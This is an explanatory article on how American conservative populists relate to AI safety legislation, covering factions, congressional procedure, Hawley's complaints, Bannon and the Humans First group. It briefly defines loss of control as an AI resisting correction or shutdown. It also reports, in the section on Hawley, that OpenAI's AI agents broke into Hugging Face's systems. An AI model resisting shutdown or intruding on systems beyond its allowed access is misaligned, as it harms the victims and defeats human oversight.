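# Conservative populists and AI safety legislation in the United States

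## The factions, the terms and the path of a bill through Congress

Conservative populists are politicians, commentators and activists on the American right who see large companies, as well as government, as a threat to ordinary people. Many especially distrust big technology companies, and since 2023 some have joined Democrats in proposing strict federal rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Other Republicans want companies to build AI quickly and with few rules, and President Trump has mostly sided with them. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Only some of them address the risk that an advanced system causes a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether populist distrust can help such a bill become law.

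### Three factions

The best-known conservative populists in the AI debate are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon. Hawley has written bills with Democrats on government testing and on liability. Bannon, once Trump's chief White House strategist, now hosts the podcast *War Room*. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an article in *The American Conservative*, places both men in a camp of "Skeptics" from the more religious and populist parts of the right. Its members fear for jobs, children and local communities, and they dislike the idea of a small elite holding so much power.

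The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials allied with Trump who want fast AI development and few rules. They include David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former "AI czar", and Marc Andreessen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They expect AI to bring cures and growth, and they believe the United States is in a race with China that it could lose by hesitating at all. They also favor preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because they do not want each state writing its own AI rules. The American Conservative describes the tech right as the smallest faction but says its money and presence at the top of government give it influence far beyond its size.

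Free-market conservatives oppose most regulation of business on principle, including regulation of AI. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chaired the Senate and House commerce committees in 2025 and 2026, have usually taken this position. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Guthrie was the first to propose the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, which would have pressed states to stop enforcing some of their AI rules for several years. A much larger group of Republicans has no strong view on AI. The American Conservative places the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in a loose pro-business middle, some by conviction and others through apathy or ignorance. They tend to vote with the tech right, but they are also the people either side has the best chance of persuading.

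Other observers divide the factions differently. Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, found four coalitions competing for Trump's attention: tech accelerationists, populists, pro-family conservatives and national-security conservatives. Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes AI products for children, told her that the other three had allied against the tech accelerationists and together made up more than 80% of Trump's base. He cited no survey for that number, and he is involved in the fight himself. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists six factions across the whole of American politics, among them the "Tech Right" and the "MAGA Populists", and uses the name "AI Populists" for a separate movement on the left. The left has its own objections to the AI companies, which is one reason Hawley can find Democratic partners.

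Individuals cross these lines so often that a faction label is a poor guide to how they will vote. Cruz fought for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The American Conservative's *Potential Vance Challengers Adopt AI Criticism Ahead Of ’28* reports that he told CNN in September 2026 that "we need substantially more regulation when it comes to AI", and suggests that a presidential campaign may be part of the reason. Vice President JD Vance is a close friend of the populist broadcaster Tucker Carlson but defends rapid AI development. Representative Jay Obernolte of California supported the moratorium and a year later introduced one of the main safety bills in the House. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, who are not usually seen as outsiders, have taken up the skeptics' concerns.

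The factions also split differently over chip exports. Sacks wants American firms to be free to sell advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. Hawley and Bannon oppose such sales, as do the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, two think tanks that are otherwise friendly to AI.

### What counts as AI safety legislation

AI safety legislation here means laws intended to reduce the risk of severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Such harms include an attack on critical infrastructure, help with a weapon of mass destruction, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' instructions or resists correction or shutdown. These laws mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. A licensing law bars a company from building or releasing a product without a permit, which the government can refuse or withdraw. A law can also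 require pre-release evaluation, which means testing a model before it is available outside the company that built it. Milder laws only require companies to publish safety plans or report accidents, and liability laws let injured people sue.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a mid-strength bill, in the House in July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The number of operations is a rough measure of the computing power used to make a model, and the threshold exempts small firms. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey of pending proposals, says the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing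 safety assessments. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", but companies would not need a license to start.

Four other kinds of bill draw on some of the same anger at the same companies:

- **Child protection.** Hawley wants Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors, a demand he repeated in 2026 after a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive products, as told in Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*.
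- **Jobs.** The Economy of the Future Commission Act, from Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would set up a commission to find ways of supporting workers as AI changes the job market.
- **Data centers.** The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would, among other things, direct the federal energy regulator to protect households from the power costs of the buildings that house AI computers.
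- **Speech.** In 2021 DeSantis championed a Florida bill against what he regarded as censorship by social media companies.

Whatever their merits, none of these proposals would require a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities or give anyone the power to stop its release. Congress could pass the first three without much changing the risk of catastrophe, so a populist's vote for a chatbot ban is weak evidence of how he would vote on licensing.

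The vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse. Gage notes that "safety" means extinction risk to one faction and bias or discrimination to another. A parent may well take it to mean a child's safety. Some bills also mix the categories on purpose. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee promoted her Trump America AI Act as a single federal rulebook with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities". The title of such a bill doesn't show which categories it covers, so one has to read the separate provisions.

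### How a bill moves, and where it stops

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. In the Senate, the member whose name comes first is the sponsor, and any others who sign on are cosponsors. A bill that journalists call by two members' names, such as a Republican's and a Democrat's, still has one sponsor. Cosponsors advertise support, but signing commits them to little. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, warns in *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of Senate Bills* (2023) against treating cosponsorship as a vote for passage, because senators sign for many reasons, including courtesy, and the text may change later. According to the research reviewed in that report, cosponsors help a bill a little in committee and hardly at all on final passage.

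The bill then goes to committee, where most bills end. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the procedure. The House Speaker sends a bill to every committee with authority over part of it, while in the Senate it usually goes to one. Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and the chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which get a hearing or a markup. A markup is the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely hold one unless they expect to win the vote, so a popular bill can fail without anyone voting against it.

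In the House, the majority party's leaders largely control which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority can usually pass them. Passing a bill is harder in the Senate because no rule lets a simple majority end debate on it, so opponents can keep talking, or threaten to. Senators can limit debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths agree (60 votes when no seat is vacant), debate can continue for at most 30 more hours before a final vote by simple majority. Some technology bills can get 60 votes. On November 9, 2026, senators voted 73 to 25 to advance the data-center bill described above. The House and Senate must also agree on an identical text.

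Congress can avoid the 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation. The law limits Senate debate on reconciliation bills, so they don't need cloture (Congressional Research Service, *The Reconciliation Process*, 2026). However, the Byrd Rule bars "extraneous" matter from these bills, such as provisions with no effect on federal spending or revenue (Congressional Research Service, *The Senate’s Byrd Rule*, 2025). Republicans tried to include the moratorium on state AI laws in their 2025 reconciliation bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A requirement to test AI models would fit poorly in a reconciliation bill because its purpose is not budgetary.

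Another route is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Members often try to attach other measures to it, because colleagues who would let a separate AI bill lapse are reluctant to block the defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan effort to add limits on chip exports to the fiscal year 2027 bill, with support from the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader in the House. The defense bill still needs cloture and a signature, but it has a deadline and many members want it to pass.

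The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If he does neither, it becomes law without his signature, except in certain cases when Congress has adjourned. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote. Overrides are rare, so Congress normally bargains with the president beforehand. For an AI safety bill, that means bargaining with Trump, who in September 2026 was calling warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX".

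A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027, and any bill not passed by the end expires, even if it got through one chamber. Sponsors who want to continue must reintroduce their bills, and they will face new committee chairs because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. Trahan has already begun to rewrite the FRONTIER Act, and according to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte.

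### The case in four premises

The hopeful argument about conservative populists is that they are hostile to the technology companies, Democrats are willing to regulate those companies, and together the two could pass AI safety laws that neither could pass alone. This argument depends on four separate premises. All four must hold, but each could be true of some people or some kinds of rule and false of others.

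1. **The hostility is lasting, and it extends to AI itself.** Much of the right's quarrel with the technology companies began with social media, years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The premise is that the feeling will outlive particular scandals and personalities, and that it concerns what the companies are now building as well as how they once treated conservative users.

2. **It turns into support for rules that reduce severe risks.** A person who is angry at an AI company can ask for many things, including a chatbot ban for children, cheaper electricity or a break-up of the firm. The premise is that a good part of this anger goes into testing, licensing, liability or other measures that make a catastrophe less likely.

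3. **It yields enough votes in Congress.** Enough means a majority in the House, 60 senators for cloture, and either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats will be in the majority from January 2027 but short of 60 in the Senate, so the premise concerns how many Republicans would join them on an actual vote.

4. **It survives when it conflicts with other conservative aims.** The same politicians may also want to beat China, to stop what they see as political bias in AI systems, to keep federal agencies small and to stay on good terms with Trump. The premise is that when a safety bill seems to threaten one of these aims, enough of them will vote for it anyway.

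## What conservative populists hold against the technology companies

Conservative populists' main complaints about the technology companies are that they silence conservatives, harm children, replace workers and hold too much wealth and power. Some also object on religious grounds to building minds or remaking human beings. A person can have one of these complaints without the others, and addressing each requires a different law.

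A hypothetical company can show which complaints bear on catastrophic risk. Suppose a small company, run by a supporter of President Trump, builds an AI model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company runs no social network, sells nothing to children, replaces nobody's job and dominates no market. A complaint that still applies to this company gives the people who hold it a reason to want AI safety legislation for its own sake. People whose complaints don't apply may lose interest once the technology companies shrink or change political sides.

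Small companies rarely have the money to train a frontier model, so the part of the case about small companies is artificial. Technology companies do change sides, though. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* describes a White House event in September 2025 at which Sam Altman of OpenAI thanked Trump for being so "pro-business". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, "until recently a pariah on the right", sat next to the president.

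### Suppression of conservative speech

Before ChatGPT appeared, the loudest complaint on the right was that the technology companies censored conservatives. After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the major social media companies shut Trump's accounts. In *The Book Corporate Monopolies Did Not Want You To Read*, the preface to *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, Hawley (2021) called the companies' conduct a "furious assault on free speech". He also recounted how Apple and Google refused to carry Parler, a small rival network, in their app stores, and how Amazon then cut off its cloud computing. Hawley had a grievance of his own, because Simon & Schuster had dropped the book over his part in contesting the 2020 election. The conservative publisher Regnery took it up, and according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Can Josh Hawley Break the Internet?*, it sold well.

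People with this complaint want a law penalizing platforms for taking down lawful posts. Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for users' posts, also protects good-faith decisions to remove material. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes bills that would keep that protection only for platforms that moderate without regard to viewpoint. Hawley's version, the Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act of 2019, would have made the largest platforms prove their political neutrality to federal regulators.

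Someone who holds only this complaint is no threat to the invented company. In the Parler story, the small company is the victim of bigger firms that could take it offline. A person who remembers the episode that way might well see a government permit for AI models as another way to shut small companies down.

The complaint has also faded as the companies have courted Trump. Hawley gave it little more than a sentence in his September 2025 speech to the National Conservatism Conference, a regular gathering of the nationalist right. Earlier conferences had discussed technology in terms of censorship, economic concentration and culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), but the 2025 conference turned to AI. The old complaint is now mostly about political bias in AI models.

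### Harm to children

Senator Josh Hawley accused the companies of "a business model of addiction" as early as 2019 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Sen. Hawley Introduces Legislation to Curb Social Media Addiction*, 2019). By 2025 he had turned to chatbots. In the conference speech he said that protecting children "should be our lodestar" when writing AI rules, and he cited internal Meta documents that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with minors. He also invited the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of confiding in ChatGPT, to tell their story to his Senate subcommittee.

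The GUARD Act, a bill that would address this complaint, says companies could face criminal penalties if their chatbots made sexual advances to children or encouraged them to hurt themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22 to 0 in April 2026.

A parent with this complaint doesn't care how big the company is or who its founder voted for. The SMART Act, Hawley's 2019 bill on addictive design, named Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, but MIT Technology Review's *A new bill would ban making social media too addictive* (2019) noted that its scope was much wider. The complaint therefore also applies to small or politically friendly companies if children can use their products. It doesn't apply to the hypothetical company, whose model might be used only by adult chemists.

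Hawley (2026) came close to ranking the two dangers in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, writing under the heading of safety that the most dangerous frontier of AI "is not the boardroom or the battlefield" but "your child's bedroom". Of the five complaints, the one about children has the clearest support from both parties. It is also the easiest to satisfy without reducing catastrophic risk.

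### Replacement of workers

In the 2025 speech, Hawley warned that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, and that factory, restaurant and bank workers would follow. He argued that "most jobs should be reserved for humans" and that only people should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents. He also wanted companies to report each time they replace a worker with a machine.

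Hawley rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, in *The American Covenant's Answer to AI*, a June 2026 essay in First Things. He argued that work gives people dignity as well as wages.

Republican Senator Josh Hawley supports measures that would keep people in driving jobs. Reason's *MAGA Conservatives, Unions Want To Crush Driverless Trucks* (2025) describes his draft bill to require a "human safety operator" behind the wheel of every autonomous vehicle. In June 2026, he backed the Teamsters union's demand that Congress bar self-driving trucks from replacing commercial drivers, according to Axios' *Republican Sen. Josh Hawley rips AI "cheerleaders," backs Teamsters union agenda* (2026).

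A trucker who loses his job to software has the same complaint whether the software comes from Google or from a startup run by a Trump donor. The complaint also applies to perfectly safe AI systems, which may be worse for workers than unreliable ones because employers will trust them sooner. A rule that only humans may sign contracts or act as legal agents would have the useful side effect of keeping AI systems out of some positions where a loss of control could do damage. But a company could obey every such rule and still build the model in the invented case.

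### Concentration of wealth and power

Hawley's The Tyranny of Big Tech is mainly about conservative populists' complaints against the technology companies. Its three parts cover the history of the Gilded Age monopolies, their modern successors and a plan for antitrust legislation (The Federalist, 2021). Hawley blames "corporate liberalism", by which he means an order in which big business and a class of professional managers run the economy with the government's help, and ordinary people lose their share in self-government. Common Dreams (2021), a left-wing outlet, found his description of it as "a political economy of aristocracy" engaging but asked what he meant by it. American Compass, a conservative group, admired the book as a political statement but thought it fell short as an analysis of monopoly policy.

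In a 2025 speech, Hawley extended the argument to AI. He said that every recent innovation from the technology companies had moved power "from us to them", and that AI would entrench the people who already had the most.

Antitrust law is the obvious remedy for the companies' power, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced two antitrust bills in April 2021. The Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act would have banned all mergers and acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *Senator Hawley Introduces The 'Trust-Busting for the Twenty-First Century Act'*. The Bust Up Big Tech Act would have stopped companies such as Amazon from selling their own goods on marketplaces they run. In his office's *Senator Hawley Introduces the Bust Up Big Tech Act* (2021), Hawley justified the second bill partly by saying that the companies used their power to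 censor opinions they disliked, so the complaints about power and speech overlap.

The $100 billion line would exempt the invented company, and breaking up a large AI developer might produce several smaller ones with the same dangerous model. Some opponents of concentration would welcome that, including the AI company co-founder who wrote Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He wants the core technology to run on anyone's laptop, and he suspects the leading AI companies of advertising its dangers to win rules that favor them.

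Being small protects a company from conservative populists more than being politically friendly does. In early 2025, Steve Bannon attacked Elon Musk even though Musk was running a cost-cutting program for Trump. According to New Lines Magazine's *Steve Bannon and Elon Musk Are Battling for the Soul of Trumpism*, Bannon said that Musk's ideology was taking the country "back a millennium to feudalism", and the feud grew so heated that Trump asked him to stop. The two were also fighting over immigration and influence, but the quarrel is still good evidence that some populists remain hostile to technology leaders who are allied with the president.

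This complaint also led to the passage in the 2025 speech that comes closest to AI safety legislation. Hawley said the government should inspect all frontier AI systems so that the public could "better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". His reason concerned the companies' power, but the rule would cover frontier models from friendly and hostile companies alike. Inspections don't seem to have been a priority at the time. *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office, quoted him on power, jobs, children and human frailty but left out the inspections.

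### The religious objection

Hawley began the same speech with Gilgamesh, the king in a Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. He criticized transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and drew the lesson that "we are creatures—not gods." He traced transhumanism to the biologist Julian Huxley and argued that it expresses contempt for ordinary people, who live by their labor and their bodies.

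Others on the religious right object more to AI itself than to human enhancement. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, made the strongest version of this objection in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, telling Woolf that AI development is one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake because it aims to create a mind greater than the human one, "a de facto God". Bannon told Blaze Media, "We are summoning the demon." Brendan Steinhauser, a campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Woolf that many evangelicals believe God gave human beings a special place that nothing else may take.

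Only a prohibition would satisfy Allen. A license would not, because Allen considers an obedient superhuman mind as blasphemous as a rebellious one. Hawley spoke of serpents in the speech but did not propose a prohibition.

The religious objection applies whatever the company's size or politics. If the invented company were building a mind greater than ours, Allen would object for a reason close to the fear of losing control. He would have less to say about a modest model that was good at biology. So the religious objection directly addresses one kind of catastrophic risk, which none of the other complaints does.

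Many religious conservatives don't share the objection that AI is blasphemous, which is its weakness. The Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May 2025 asked for caution but also wanted the AI revolution to go on "accelerating responsibly". In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, Kim (2026) wrote as president of the National Association of Evangelicals that believers must shape AI, and he welcomed its "transformational opportunities". A rebuttal to the conference speeches, published in The American Conservative, called transhumanism "a fringe notion" and thought it silly to treat it as conservatism's main enemy. Hawley himself wrote in First Things that AI "is not inherently evil" and is "a tool", and a tool can be put to good use under good rules. On this point he is nearer to the evangelical mainstream than to Allen.

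### Hawley's route to severe harm

By 2026 Hawley was talking about dangers that didn't fit neatly into any of the five complaints. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and he opened an investigation. At a hearing on September 30, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. But he imagined agents crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank, and said whoever recklessly made such a product should be responsible for the damage.

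He had made a similar argument about chatbots and children, saying that the company that makes a product is responsible for the harm it causes. Unlike the complaints about speech or monopoly, this argument applies fully to a small company with allies in the White House. It also lets a politician support laws against severe harm without believing that AI could cause human extinction, which probably makes it easier for other Republicans to follow him. But it supports liability after an accident more than testing beforehand.

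In November 2026, after heavy Republican losses in the midterm elections, Hawley also urged his colleagues to legislate before they lost their Senate majority. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), his plans included a national moratorium on data centers, which would slow the industry down without any testing of models.

### The record from 2018 to 2022

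Congress had several years before ChatGPT to turn the earlier complaints into law. Section 230 attracted the most bills. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021) counted 26 proposals to amend it in the Congress of 2019 and 2020. In July 2021 the Republicans on the House commerce committee released a slate of 32 technology bills, as the law firm Steptoe noted. Congress amended Section 230 once in this period, in 2018, before Hawley entered the Senate. That narrow change allowed certain sex-trafficking claims against websites. None of the later proposals to amend Section 230 had passed by February 2024, when the Congressional Research Service reviewed them.

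Hawley's SMART Act would have banned infinite scrolling and automatic playback and set a default limit of 30 minutes a day on each social media platform. LegiScan's *SMART Act* (2019) shows that the bill went to a Senate committee the day he introduced it, but it never became law.

Antitrust came closest to success. Hawley's proposed merger ban expired when that Congress ended on January 3, 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the Bust Up Big Tech Act also failed. Two bipartisan bills had better prospects. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have limited the largest platforms' power to favor their own products, and the Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's control of their app stores. HuffPost's *Big Tech And Its Congressional Allies Kill Most — But Not All* reported that advocates insisted both had enough support to pass the Senate. Congress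 left both out of its year-end spending law. It also left out the Kids Online Safety Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2022 U.S. Tech Policy Roundup*.

The spending law that President Biden signed on December 29, 2022 did include three smaller antitrust measures. Clifford Chance's *President Biden Signs Omnibus Spending Bill Containing Trio of Antitrust Bills* (2022) described them as significant but less sweeping than the bills that failed. One raised the fees that companies pay the government when they propose large mergers. Another helped state attorneys general in federal antitrust cases, and the third required merging companies to disclose certain foreign subsidies. The fee bill came from Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Chuck Grassley, among others, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Neither senator is a conservative populist, but the American Principles Project,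 a conservative populist group, had endorsed all three measures and celebrated their passage in *Congress Passes Big Tech Antitrust Bills in Omnibus Package* (2022).

In five years, Congress passed four laws on these three subjects, one creating an exception for sex trafficking and three adjusting antitrust procedure. None of them was Hawley's bill. He did get a ban on TikTok on federal devices into the 2022 spending law, but it targeted a Chinese-owned app and had little to do with the power of American companies.

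### What the record predicts for AI

The record on Section 230 is a good reason to ignore the number of bills on a subject. It also shows that two parties can oppose the same companies without agreeing on a law. *What Has Congress Been Doing on Section 230?* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2025) found that Democrats tended to blame the provision for letting harmful content spread, while Republicans blamed it for giving platforms cover to censor. Both could denounce Section 230 at the same hearing and never agree on a replacement, because Democrats wanted the companies to remove more content and Republicans wanted them to remove less. An AI bill has better chances if its Republican and Democratic sponsors want the same provision for compatible reasons.

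Even agreement between the parties may not lead to a vote. The two large antitrust bills had support in both parties but never reached the Senate floor, although Democrats controlled both chambers and the White House in 2022. Hawley described the same obstacle four years later, after a bill he wrote with Democrat Dick Durbin to help victims of child exploitation sue technology companies passed in committee unanimously and then stalled. KBIA's *Hawley says social media addiction ruling should end federal protection* (2026) reports his claim that the companies spend heavily to keep such bills from reaching the floor. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it fits what the antitrust advocates said in 2022. The coming change of majority may not help much. Chuck Schumer led the Senate when the antitrust bills died, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats reelected him as their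 leader on December 1, 2026.

The record is a weaker guide in other respects. The failed antitrust bills threatened the way the largest companies make their money. A testing requirement would probably cost them far less, though they might fight just as hard against a permit requirement that could delay a release. Democrats also needed ten Republican votes to end debate on a bill when the Senate was divided 50 to 50, but will need four with the 56 seats they will hold from January 2027.

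Congress has also passed a stricter technology law since then. The Take It Down Act of 2025, which is meant to stop the spread of intimate images and deepfakes published without consent, had wide bipartisan support and an endorsement from Melania Trump. It dealt with a harm that voters could easily picture and had the White House's support, two advantages that a law on testing frontier models would so far lack.

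## Right-populist media and the campaign groups

Conservative populists who want rules for frontier models get little help from the White House, so they rely on broadcasters and campaign groups to pressure Republican politicians. The best-known broadcaster is Steve Bannon, who hosts the podcast *War Room*. The most visible campaign group is Humans First, which organized a letter to President Trump in May 2026 and a national day of protest in July. Employees of an AI safety nonprofit set up the group, and a former leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement of 2009, now runs it. Several conservative outlets call the group a fake.

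### What the outlets tell their audiences

Bannon presents AI to his listeners as a spiritual danger and a grab for power. In an episode that Salon quoted while Congress was debating the 2025 budget bill, he called the heads of the AI companies "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said "the most irresponsible people" were carrying out the greatest change in human history for money, power and eternal life. Joe Allen, then a correspondent on the show, told Salon that the horsemen were a figure of speech, but he thought Bannon was being much more literal in calling transhumanism a blasphemy of the Holy Spirit.

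Bannon also makes a secular argument. In a clip from RealAmericasVoice, *BANNON ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE* (2025), he said that opening a nail salon on Capitol Hill involves more regulation than the whole of AI. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, makes the same comparison with a ham sandwich, according to NDTV's *MAGA Divided Over AI As Trump Pushes For Rapid Expansion*.

Bannon's demands were more moderate than his language when he spoke to NPR in September 2026. WYSO's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026) reports that he wanted immediate executive action, then legislation, and eventually perhaps a regulator like the Atomic Energy Commission, which once oversaw American nuclear technology. He did not want to halt American AI development. He also suspected the companies of seeking rules that would give the largest of them a "moat" and shift their financial risks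 onto the public. Opponents of licensing make the same point about moats, so Bannon's distrust could turn him against a particular licensing bill.

Blaze Media, whose best-known host is Glenn Beck, doesn't seem to have a single position. It has published both Bannon's warning about summoning a demon and the entrepreneur's essay accusing the leading companies of advertising AI's dangers for their own benefit.

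On the other side, Townhall, the Daily Wire and The Dossier put more effort into discrediting AI's critics than praising the technology. The Dossier is a newsletter by Jordan Schachtel, who argues that AI safety is a new name for censorship. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he wrote that "safety" can mean protecting children one moment and suppressing inconvenient speech the next. His argument draws on the older conservative complaint about social media companies. Kremer uses the same complaint, so the two sides are competing to win over people with the same resentment. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) defends Trump's AI Action Plan and reproduces posts from the Innovation Council, a group that exists to support such policies.

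Fox News has featured both sides. In July 2026 its website published Schmad's (2026) investigation of Humans First, and in September its radio service broadcast Toldi's *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I* (2026).

### From a broadcast to a politician's office

The best-known case of populist pressure on a senator came in the summer of 2025. Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz on the moratorium on state AI laws. Woolf reports that the compromise collapsed after Bannon and others contacted her office in outrage. Seventeen Republican governors had also objected to the moratorium, so it is hard to say how much of the result was due to Bannon.

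Allen told Woolf that influence also runs in the opposite direction, which would mean that a broadcaster needs sympathetic politicians nearly as much as they need him. People look to politicians "for social proof", he said, meaning that they learn from them what to think. Trump's friendliness toward technology leaders encourages conservatives to trust them, while a Republican like Blackburn who criticizes them gives the same voters permission to be suspicious.

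In March 2026, for example, Allen went on *War Room* to promote a tour of public meetings by Humans First and promised that "very notable figures" would join him at the Florida capitol. According to Spitfire News, two of them were Kremer and Alice Rothbauer, the vice chairman of a county Republican party. Kremer also led a group to the office of Daniel Perez, the speaker of the Florida House, to demand that he pass Governor DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. The state senate had approved the bill, but Perez said the House would not vote on it.

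Bannon's audience and contacts helped get people to lobby a politician in both cases. Blackburn, however, was negotiating over a provision that many Republicans already disliked, and she only had to withdraw her support. Perez could block the Florida bill by doing nothing, and a committee chair can likewise block AI safety legislation by ignoring the people who lobby him. The Florida bill was also a child-protection measure that would have required a parent's permission for a child's account with a chatbot companion.

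### Statements and a stage shared with the left

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has done much to bring conservative populists together with the left. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. The signers included Bannon, Beck, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, according to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs 2026).

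A ban on superintelligence is stricter than any license, and it addresses loss of control directly. Signing the statement is therefore better evidence of concern about catastrophe than complaining about censorship or chatbots would be. But neither man holds office, and they risked little by signing. Bannon later said that he did not want to halt American development, which is compatible with his signature because a ban on one future kind of system would not affect today's products. His remark does suggest that he would argue about which systems to ban.

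In January 2026 the institute invited about 90 political and civic leaders to a hotel in New Orleans. Church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives, according to an account on the website of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which was released in March. Its endorsers range from the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders to the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America. Its principles, which are broad enough for all of these groups, are to keep humans in charge, avoid concentrations of power, protect children and families, and hold companies accountable.

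The institute also paid for an $8 million advertising campaign in early 2026. The advertisements Combs describes are about friendships, first dates, creativity and the "hands" that built America, and they end with a call to regulate AI. These subjects presumably reach more people than superintelligence does, but they could just as easily build support for a law on chatbots or jobs as for one on superintelligence.

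On September 15, 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders spoke at the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Sanders said that regulating AI was "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". On China, Sanders asked for a treaty and Bannon for a complete technological quarantine. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, observed that the speakers largely agreed on the need for stronger safeguards but not on what those should be.

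Sanders announced at the event that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence with Representative Greg Casar, another progressive. Bannon can praise such a bill on his show, but it needs the support of Republicans in Congress, which a joint event does not provide.

### Humans First from its founding to the July protests

Humans First began inside the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Incorporation records that Fox News reviewed list the center's staff as the group's first employees. NBC News had earlier reported that the center lent Humans First its start-up money, according to the Fox passage that Townhall reprints. Sources beyond these hostile outlets also link the group to the center. An organizer told Spitfire News in March 2026 that the center had incubated Humans First. The New York Times wrote that the group "was spun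 out of" the center, in a story the Miami Herald carried as *From Indiana to Idaho, a backlash against AI gathers momentum*.

The group presented itself as nonpartisan at first. Allen left *War Room* after five years to help start it. Kremer was its director of conservative coalitions, and Alexander McCoy was its director for the left. The group first posted on social media at the end of February and had held nine public meetings by late March.

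More than fifty people came to a meeting in a Manhattan church that month. Spitfire News reported that all three organizers who spoke had backgrounds in left-wing campaigning and that the audience appeared to lean liberal. Allen sat in a back corner. The organizers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from "Big AI", meaning 11 listed companies and their large investors. Amid complaints about jobs and surveillance, they kept to the original mission by telling the audience that AI could surpass human intelligence and kill everyone.

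This arrangement lasted about another month. In April, Humans First announced that Kremer would become its chair and that it would now consist of "grassroots conservatives" fighting for "an America First AI policy". The progressive staff would leave to form their own organization, according to the press release quoted in *The Dossier*. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Kremer, who helped organize the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021, said that the bipartisan version had been a great idea in theory, but that in practice "our lexicon is different, the way we operate, the way we work".

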